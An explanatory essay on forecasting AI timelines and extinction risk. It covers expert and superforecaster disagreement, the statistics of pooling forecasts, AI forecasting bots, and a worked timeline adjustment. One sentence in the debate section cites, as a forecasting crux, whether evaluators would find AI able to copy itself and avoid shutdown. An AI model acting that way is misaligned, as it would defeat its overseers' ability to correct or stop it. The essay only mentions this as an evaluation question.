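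### The gap on extinction

Forecasts of extinction differ from timelines because a forecaster who gave a high probability can never be proved right, and humanity's survival would barely count against them. The median XPT expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Someone who now considers both figures equally credible, and finds humanity alive in 2100, should update as follows:

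0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

In other words, their confidence in the superforecasters' figure would rise from 50% to 50.7% after most of a century.

Estimates varied widely around both medians. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. Some of the gap between the groups comes from different timelines. The superforecasters' estimates more than quadrupled when they assumed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070. That would put their median above 1.5%, still well below the experts' upper estimates.

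The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered disease, so part of the disagreement may reflect different general views of how fragile the world is.

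The wording of such questions can change the answers enormously. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", rather than as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

### Why debate did not close it

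The tournament paid participants to persuade one another, yet after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) considered this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence perfectly rationally. It makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon show they were wrong. In line with this, those most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

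In a smaller follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave debate a better chance to change minds. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median skeptic spent 80. Both groups learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, not to the debate.

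The two groups agreed more closely on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a collapse in well-being, within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. They differed most over how soon the danger would come. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

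The two groups started from different assumptions. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to long theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap for a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A small effect is partly unavoidable, since people who expected one question to settle their dispute would already disagree less.

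### What a missing correlation can show

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasters' short-range records therefore give little reason to prefer some of their long-run risk estimates over others.

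This result is weaker than it looks, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. To illustrate with invented reliabilities, suppose better forecasters really do give lower risk estimates, with a true correlation of −0.4, but only 15% of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill and 80% of the variation in risk estimates reflects settled opinion. The expected measured correlation is then −0.14. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament would probably have missed the relationship. If half of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill, the expected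 measured correlation would be −0.25, and the tournament would probably have detected it.

Experts and superforecasters also scored almost the same, so their accuracy could not separate the camps. Many questions concerned climate technology or weapons, and the few on AI all depended on the same burst of progress. A better test would need more questions about AI and more variety in their outcomes. Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

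The result counts against the claim that the best forecasters have clearly sided with one camp. It gives no reason to believe the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their past success, or the experts' 3% because they were less surprised by AI's mathematics scores. But it doesn't make the two figures equally credible, so readers still have to judge the arguments for each.

One measure did favor the skeptics. Participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. But someone can know what a panel thinks without knowing what AI will do, and about half of this panel were superforecasters, who tended to give low estimates.

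### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating from a trusted theory. Astronomers combine the two for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events and no such theory. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about data in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*: extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but that trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

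That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. A good track record might support it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first forecaster was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

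This figure depends heavily on the setup, in which the two forecasters predict different events and only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. If both forecast the same independent events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 800 events would be enough. Researchers could therefore measure skill at small probabilities by asking forecasters about many rare events, such as bank failures or large earthquakes. They would still have to assume, without evidence, that this skill carries over to forecasting extinction from AI.

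Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. They suspect that estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. But who must justify a policy is irrelevant to how large the risk is.

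Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has correctly predicted past AI milestones deserves some trust about future ones, if the milestones are clearly defined and matter. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it unimportant, because the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams.

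The main reply is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends assigning probabilities even to unique and rare events, and considers them useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus. The argument can be put as a formula. Suppose a safety measure costs C, and would remove a share r of the risk of a disaster that would cost L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, it is worth adopting if

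probability of disaster > C ÷ (r × L)

If the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the measure, and the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above 1%. A government that rejects the measure as not worth its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it refuses to give a number. If it states the probability, other people can challenge it.

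This reply shows that a government can't avoid taking a position on the risk, but not that any particular estimate is good. It also leaves out fairness and rights, which could justify rejecting a measure that passes the test. And the formula requires r, the difference the measure would make, which can't be worked out from a single figure for total risk. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, the overall risk from an asteroid heading for Earth might be close to zero because people would try to deflect it, but that would be a terrible reason not to deflect it.

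Whether the disagreement between estimates matters depends on how high the risk must be to justify a measure. If the threshold is 1%, the experts' 3% estimate supports the measure and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not, so the weakness of the evidence is a serious problem. If the threshold is 0.1%, both estimates support it. One of the skeptics in the follow-up debate thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk also needs evidence, because it is a judgment about that risk.

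### Distrust works in both directions

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, objected to treating the weakness of AI forecasts as a reason to relax, as people sometimes do. He argued that not knowing what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that existential risk from AI is one distant possibility among many. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* argued that real uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

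Suppose an expert's median date for HLMI is ten years away, with an 80% range of 5 to 20 years. A reader who doubts the expert's precision might double the width of the range on a logarithmic scale, making it 2.5 to 40 years. The median stays the same, but the probability that HLMI arrives within five years and the probability that it takes more than 20 both rise from 10% to 26%. To move the median later, the reader needs separate evidence that the expert's dates tend to be too early.

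A reader who doubts a risk estimate given as a single probability should move toward whatever they would have believed without it, since there is no range of dates to widen. That starting estimate needs its own defense. Cowen's side could say that none of around a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, so it should be close to zero. Alexander answers that roughly a dozen human ancestors each gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped them out, so it should be close to 100%. Both comparisons are loose, and choosing between them takes as much argument as settling the original question.

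Doubt about a very low estimate usually raises it, because there is little room below. If someone calculates a 0.1% risk but sees a 5% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 10% in that case, their overall estimate should be

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.6%

A very high estimate tends to fall for the same reason.

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord warns against the subtler mistake of using uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. Ord's own 80% range for transformative AI ran from 3 to 100 years, and a minister who hears such a range might plan only for the distant end. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as normal because experts also consider it credible that it won't. Waiting for experts to agree is no safer, since Ord expects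 the uncertainty to last until the changes are already under way.

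## Combining the judgments of many forecasters

Most published AI timelines and risk estimates are averages or medians of many people's answers. Whoever produces them must choose how much weight to give each person's answer and which formula combines them, and either choice can change the result substantially. Economists have studied the weights since 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger derived the best way to combine two forecasts.

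### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Two equally accurate forecasters each get half the weight, however correlated their errors are. If one is more accurate, a higher correlation shifts weight toward that person, and a high enough correlation gives the other a negative weight. A negative weight can make sense because, if two economists share a blind spot and one has it worse, the gap between their forecasts shows in which direction both are wrong.

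If two forecasters have typical errors of 1 and 1.2 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the better forecaster is 0.68. The combined forecast then has a typical error of 0.93 points, compared with 0.95 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecaster alone. Most of the improvement comes from combining the forecasts, and very little from choosing the weights well.

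In practice, nobody knows σ₁, σ₂ and ρ, so an analyst has to estimate them from past errors. Using any weight other than the best one adds

(weight used − best weight)² × (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

to the expected squared error. Equal weights are off by 0.18 in this example. An estimated weight will therefore do worse than equal weights, on average, unless its standard error is below 0.18, which takes about 24 independent past forecasts if errors are normally distributed. With a shorter record, the analyst should ignore the difference in accuracy even though it is real.

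Estimating the variances and correlations of forecasters' errors is harder for larger panels. For 40 panelists, the analyst must estimate 40 variances and 780 correlations. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed half a century of research and found that methods that ignore the correlations have generally beaten methods that try to estimate them. Simple averages have also been hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equally weighted average of several methods came third on yearly data.

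Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained it in 2009 much as the example does. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes their finding that a simple average can win when the best weights are close to equal, because estimating those weights adds error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that forecasts vary so much that standard tests can't detect a difference between two sets of weights unless the weights are surprisingly far apart. If so, some studies that found no benefit from better weights could not have detected one. Under either explanation, someone choosing between 0.93 and 0.95 loses little by taking the average.

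### Whether some economists are really better

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many ways of weighting forecasts from the European Central Bank's panel of economists, including weights based on past performance and trimmed means, which drop the most extreme forecasts. Few methods beat the simple average for growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, but after allowing for the number of methods they had tried, the researchers warned against assuming that the improvement would last.

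That allowance matters because if an analyst tests 20 worthless methods, each with an independent 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one looks better is 64%. In the working-paper version, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (2010), Kenny, Genre and colleagues had judged the inflation result significant even after such a correction, but they later changed their verdict.

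Analysts can also constrain the weights. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, by Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, found that optimal weights are workable on the same panel, even with many forecasters, if the weights must all be positive and sum to one. These constraints rule out the large negative weights that estimation errors tend to produce.

Weighting forecasters by their records helps only if the records reflect skill. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, tested whether they do, using 309 members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) from 1968 to 2009. They divided each squared error by the panel's average for that quarter, so that nobody was penalized for forecasting in a difficult year, and averaged the results for each person. Then they randomly shuffled the forecasts among each quarter's participants, recalculated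 everyone's score, and repeated this 1,000 times. The shuffled scores show how much panelists would seem to differ if they were all equally skilled.

In forecasts of current-quarter output, the panelist who did better than 95% of the others had squared errors a quarter as large as the panel's average. Luck could explain this, because in most of the shuffles the panelist in the same position had squared errors between 0.16 and 0.33 times the average. Many of the panelists with the best scores had made only a few forecasts. Among panelists with at least ten, the best did better than luck would explain on current-quarter inflation and year-ahead output, but not on current-quarter output or year-ahead inflation. The clearest evidence of unequal skill was at the bottom, where a few panelists did far worse than chance could explain.

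Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, repeated the test with a method that preserves the correlations in errors across panelists and quarters, and found convincing evidence that some individuals are better. But skill may not be fixed. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that some members of the European panel were relatively accurate in calm periods and others in volatile ones. Weights estimated in a calm decade would therefore favor the wrong people in a crisis.

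The average SPF panelist in the study by D'Agostino and colleagues made 20 forecasts, fewer than the two dozen needed in the example above. Dropping the few panelists with terrible records is easier to justify than ranking the good ones.

### Where selection has worked

Forecasting tournaments have been kinder to selection. In 2015 David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed judging people by what they add to the group:

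contribution = group's score with the person − group's score without them

Budescu and Chen averaged each person's contribution to the group's accuracy over many questions, removed everyone whose contribution was negative, and weighted the rest by the size of their contribution. This measure differs from ordinary accuracy because it depends on what the other members forecast. Suppose the others give an event an average chance of 60%, and it happens. Someone who also said 60% contributes nothing, while someone who said 90% moved the average in the right direction. Among 1,233 people who forecast nearly 200 current events, these weights beat both the simple average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Budescu and Chen also found that the method improved the combined forecasts of the European Central Bank's panel, which is the best evidence against always using equal weights for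 economists.

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, went further in a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015. Its most accurate combinations gave more weight to people who had good records and updated often, and then *extremized* the result, moving it away from 50%:

new odds = (old odds)^a

With a equal to 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

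The case for extremizing depends on forecasters having different evidence. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each then finds a separate clue that doubles the odds. Each will forecast 67%, so their average will also be 67%. Someone who had all five clues would multiply the odds by 32 and forecast 97%. But if all five had found the same clue, 67% would already be right.

Experts on AI mostly read the same papers and try the same systems, so the case for extremizing their forecasts is weak. Extremizing would also have made some past errors worse. With a equal to 2, the 9.3% chance that superforecasters gave to the score AI reached on the MATH benchmark becomes about 1%. The same formula turns a 1% estimate of extinction risk into 0.01%, and no set of outcomes could show whether that was an improvement.

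These tournament results don't really contradict D'Agostino and colleagues. The Good Judgment Project had volunteers of widely varying ability and hundreds of questions that resolved within months, while SPF panelists are all professionals and get one new set of outcomes a quarter. Selecting forecasters by past accuracy should work best when their skill varies widely and their records are long. People forecasting AI timelines have no record on the final question.

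### Errors that a panel shares

However good the weights are, averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then for an average of n forecasts

variance of the error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first never does. As with correlated questions, a correlated panel is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

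| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, a panel of 100 is about as accurate as 1.7 independent forecasters. Its typical error is 78% of a single forecaster's, compared with 80% for a panel of ten.

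Economists' forecast errors are strongly correlated. D'Agostino and colleagues observed that in some quarters almost every SPF panelist's forecast was too high, and in others almost every one was too low. Shared data and shared shocks would produce this even without herding.

A forecaster with different errors can therefore improve a combined forecast more than many similar ones. Suppose the errors of a huge panel's members have a correlation of 0.6, so that the panel's average has a squared error of 0.6σ². An outsider has a squared error of 1.5σ², worse than any panelist's, but uncorrelated errors. Bates and Granger's formula gives the outsider a weight of 29%, which cuts the combined squared error by 29%. Adding another thousand ordinary panelists instead would barely reduce it.

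Across the 38 resolved questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If accuracy scores were roughly normal, that is like moving from the 50th percentile of participants to the 84th. The gain was more than five times the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups, so combining forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from.

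Some of this gain is automatic. For Brier scores,

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the individual forecasts

The average forecast always scores at least as well as the average member (lower scores are better), even in a group that knows nothing. The median usually benefits similarly, but this isn't guaranteed. Beating a typical individual is therefore an easy test to pass, and even the tournament's median showed no sign of beating a trend line. Pooling also could not correct the underestimates of AI progress that superforecasters and experts shared.

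### Mean, median or odds

After weighting the forecasters, the analyst still has to combine their probabilities into a single probability. Three common rules for doing this are the mean, the median and the *geometric mean of odds*. To use the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasters, and converts the result back to a probability.

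| Three forecasters' probabilities | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 30%, 5% | 42% | 37% | 30% |
| 30%, 1%, 0.1% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 1% |

The choice of rule matters moderately in the first row. In the second row, which has a spread of answers like that for extinction from AI, one rule gives a risk ten times as high as another.

Each rule suits a different explanation of why forecasters disagree. If one of the three has the right model of the world, and each is equally likely to be right, then the chance of the event is the mean, 10.4%. But the forecaster who said 30% accounts for almost all of that figure. If that person was careless or wanted to alarm people, the mean is badly wrong and the median is safer. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if all three are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and their errors tend to multiply or divide the odds.

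The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the lowest forecast in the second row falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean falls only from 10.37% to 10.33% and the median stays at 1%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 1.6% to 0.35%. A single forecast of 0% would reduce it to zero. This sensitivity is useful only if forecasters who say 0.001% can really distinguish it from 0.1%, and few have ever had to show that they can.

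The best-known risk estimates from the XPT are medians, so they give little indication of how high the highest answers were. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, for example, but a quarter of the answers were 12% or more and another quarter were between 3% and 12%, so the mean must be at least 3.8% and could be several times that. If one survey reports a median and another reports a mean, the results may differ because of the formulas rather than because the experts disagree.

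### Averaging probabilities or dates

Combining timelines involves another choice, because each expert gives a curve of probabilities by year. An analyst can average the experts' probabilities for each year, or average the years in which their curves reach each probability.

Suppose one expert expects a milestone around 2030 and another around 2050, each with a standard deviation of two years. Averaging their probabilities gives an 80% range of 2028 to 2052, with almost no chance of arrival around 2040. Averaging their dates gives a narrow 80% range of 2037 to 2043, when both experts consider arrival nearly impossible. Averaging dates can be reasonable when people share a model and differ slightly about its inputs. When they disagree about how AI progress works, averaging probabilities is better because it keeps both possibilities.

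It has a cost when the individual forecasters are well calibrated. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that if calibrated forecasters give differing probabilities, the average of those probabilities is not calibrated and lies too close to the middle. Averaged distributions have a matching fault, which is that they are too wide. The reason is that disagreement enters twice. Call the average variance of the individual distributions V, and the variance of their centers D. The averaged distribution has a variance of V + D. But if the forecasters are calibrated,

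expected squared error of the averaged center = V − D

Disagreement among forecasters makes their pooled distribution wider, while averaging their central estimates makes the forecast more accurate. Suppose the forecasters are individually well calibrated, their distributions have an average variance of 4, and their central estimates have a variance of 1. The pooled distribution then has a variance of 5 when 3 would be right, so its ranges are about 29% too wide.

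Forecasters tend to give ranges that are too narrow at long horizons, which can offset the extra width that pooling adds when they disagree. Suppose panelists' errors have a variance of 4 but each panelist claims a variance of only 2, so each person's ranges should be 1.4 times as wide. If their central forecasts have a variance of 1, the pooled distribution has a variance of 2 + 1 = 3. This equals the average forecast's expected squared error, 4 − 1 = 3, so the pooled ranges have the right width even though every member is overconfident. If each had claimed a variance of 1, even the pooled ranges would have been too narrow. An analyst should check that the members were calibrated before narrowing or extremizing their average, and nobody can yet check this for AI timelines.

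### What the AI researchers' headline year depends on

The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much these choices matter. Adamczewski reanalyzed the answers using different curves, a different pooling rule and a different treatment of the questions.

| Question and pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
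| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the organizers' gamma curves with curves that pass through all three of each respondent's points. The curve fitting had looked like the most worrying step, because the gamma curves can pass through only two of the three points and fitted some people very badly. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Replacing the curves presumably made little difference because most of the original fits were acceptable.

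The pooling rule made more difference. The median produced a more confident forecast than the mean, with lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same answer whether an analyst pools probabilities or dates, and had very little confidence that it was an improvement. The alternatives had worse problems. Averaging dates did not work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds failed because, for nearly every year, some respondents' probabilities were at or indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could make it work only by capping extreme answers, and it roughly matched the mean of probabilities when everything below 10% counted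 as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. The mean of probabilities therefore discards much of what confident respondents were trying to express.

None of this changed the median year as much as the wording of the question did. The survey asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outdo people at every *task*, and others about machines that outdo people at every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. But the survey's published median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents to the occupations question had also first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It's hard to believe that either of these other differences justifies a 69-year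 gap.

A second wording effect appears within the tasks question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 20. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist within a certain number of years, and their median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Researchers from the same population thus appeared to put the 50% date at about 2043 or 2063, depending on which number they were asked for.

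Asking more researchers does not reduce this kind of error, because everyone who reads the same question is affected in the same way. The error acts like the ρ term in the formula for shared errors. The survey's published margin of error is small because thousands of people took part, but it covers only chance variation in who answered.

Users of the survey have mostly reported the earlier date. Adamczewski examined 20 articles that cited it and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the tasks figure, and one gave both. To prevent this kind of selection, Adamczewski combined the two questions with equal weight, which produced the 2073 date in the table. Neither group of respondents gave that date, however, and if one question is much better than the other, combining them makes the estimate worse than using the better question alone. Adamczewski also recommends publishing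 the spread of opinion, which is more informative than any central year. The middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a probability of anywhere from 1% to 60%.

### AI systems as members of the panel

AI systems now forecast well enough to join a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, whose questions cover economic data, prices, conflicts and current events. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

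Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, which isn't how they usually forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it makes a good point that models may copy the market prices they are shown. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A panel that already uses market prices would gain almost nothing from adding such a model.

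Metaculus's tournaments avoid an outdated human baseline because ten of its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. The bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' pooled forecasts with those of the ten best bots. A negative score means the humans did better.

| Tournament | Ten best bots against ten professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
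| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores for 2026 are too close to zero to show that the humans were better. Individual humans still have a small edge. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professionals took the top four places when everyone competed separately. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, describes thinking in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans and considering them close a year later.

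The same tournaments also test whether it helps to select forecasters before pooling them. In summer 2026, the team of ten selected bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −12 is like giving 70% to an outcome when the opponent gave it 79%. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten did somewhat better, and larger teams did progressively worse up to about 50 members. Metaculus chose the spring teams using the bots' scores on questions that the professionals had not answered, so hindsight does not explain the result.

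Among the forecasting bots on Metaculus, a simple pool of all the bots did much worse than a selected group, which is the opposite of the usual finding for economists. The bots varied enormously in quality because anyone could enter one, and about 200 separate questions had resolved within months to show which were good. Panels of economists don't vary as much in quality or get results on so many questions so quickly. Once Metaculus had selected good bots, the number in the pool made little difference, as the formula for shared errors would predict for systems that use many of the same language models and news services. The maker of the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring included the model Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

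Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not extend to questions about AI. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Some experts doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast. But if human and AI forecasters are wrong in the same direction, adding AI forecasters to a panel won't correct the error. AI forecasters have also done worse on conditional questions, at least in a test about a year earlier, and many risk estimates are conditional, such as the chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid.

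An organizer who wants to add AI systems to a panel on AI timelines should therefore check how often the systems' past errors on AI questions differed from the human members' errors. If the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, a hundred systems together should get about as much weight as one.

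## A worked adjustment of an AI timeline, and its use in decisions

This example applies lessons from economists' forecasting records to an invented AI timeline. A panel of experts predicts when AI will be able to carry out month-long software projects without help. The panel's median forecast is five years from now, and its 80% range runs from 2.5 to 10 years.

### Fixing the event

Anyone using this forecast needs to know exactly what the panel predicted. A usable definition might be that an AI system on public sale completes, without human help, at least 80 of 100 secret projects that each took a skilled engineer about a month. A named outside evaluator would run the test, with a replacement named in advance in case that evaluator closes.

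This step comes first because AI researchers' dates for automating all tasks and all occupations differ by 69 years. If the panel answered a vaguer question than the one a reader cares about, no formula can convert its answer, and someone has to ask the panel again.

The rule should also specify which version of the data counts, because evaluators revise AI test results just as statistics offices revise economic data. In September 2026 the UK's statistics office announced a new way of measuring hours worked. According to the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report*, this raised estimated growth in output per hour for 2009–24 from about 0.5% a year to nearly 1%. The grade a 2010 productivity forecast gets therefore depends on when someone grades it.

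### Widening the range

The panel's limits are its median divided by 2 and multiplied by 2. On a logarithmic scale, widening the range by a factor of 1.9 means raising that 2 to the power 1.9, which gives 3.73:

5 ÷ 3.73 = 1.3 years

5 × 3.73 = 19 years

The median is still five years, but the chance of arrival within two years rises from 4.5% to 19%. (These figures assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution and that the milestone arrives eventually.)

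The factor of 1.9 suits forecasters whose 80% ranges have contained about half of outcomes. It comes from other fields, because no AI panel has a long enough record to calculate one. It also fits individual experts better than a panel's averaged distribution, which is already wider because the experts disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' averaged probabilities needed no widening on the four AI questions that resolved. It is therefore also defensible to use a factor of 1.4, the low end of what US economists needed for forecasts more than a year ahead.

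### Adding a trend and a possible break

Suppose extending the recent trend in test results gives a median of 4 years and an 80% range of 2 to 8 years. Farmer and Lafond's results for noisy technologies, with ten years of data, imply a similar range that extends to about 10 years.

A trend forecast deserves some weight because even the 2022 tournament's median forecasts showed no sign of beating trend lines. Half is a reasonable starting weight, since no record shows that either method is better for this milestone. Averaging the two forecasts' probabilities lowers the chance of arrival within two years to 14%. The chance falls even though the trend points to an earlier date, because the trend's range is narrower than the panel's widened range.

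The trend forecast assumes that the pace of progress won't change much. To allow for a break, the trend's half of the weight can be divided among three cases:

- The trend continues (60%), with a median of four years.
- The pace doubles (20%), with a median of two years.
- The pace falls to a quarter (20%), with a median of 16 years.

The panel's half needs no such addition, because the errors used to set the widening factor already include some breaks. A doubling is plausible, since METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. But the 20% figures are guesses, because nobody has counted how often AI trends break.

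The chance of arrival within two years is now

0.5 × 18.6% + 0.5 × (0.6 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 0%) = 17%

| | Median (years) | 80% range (years) | Chance within 2 years | Chance of taking over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's own forecast | 5 | 2.5 to 10 | 4.5% | 10% |
| Widened by 1.9 | 5 | 1.3 to 19 | 19% | 25% |
| Trend added at half weight | 4.3 | 1.7 to 13 | 14% | 15% |
| Breaks added | 4.5 | 1.5 to 17.5 | 17% | 22% |
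| Milder version: widened by 1.4, trend at quarter weight, breaks added | 4.8 | 1.8 to 14 | 12% | 18% |

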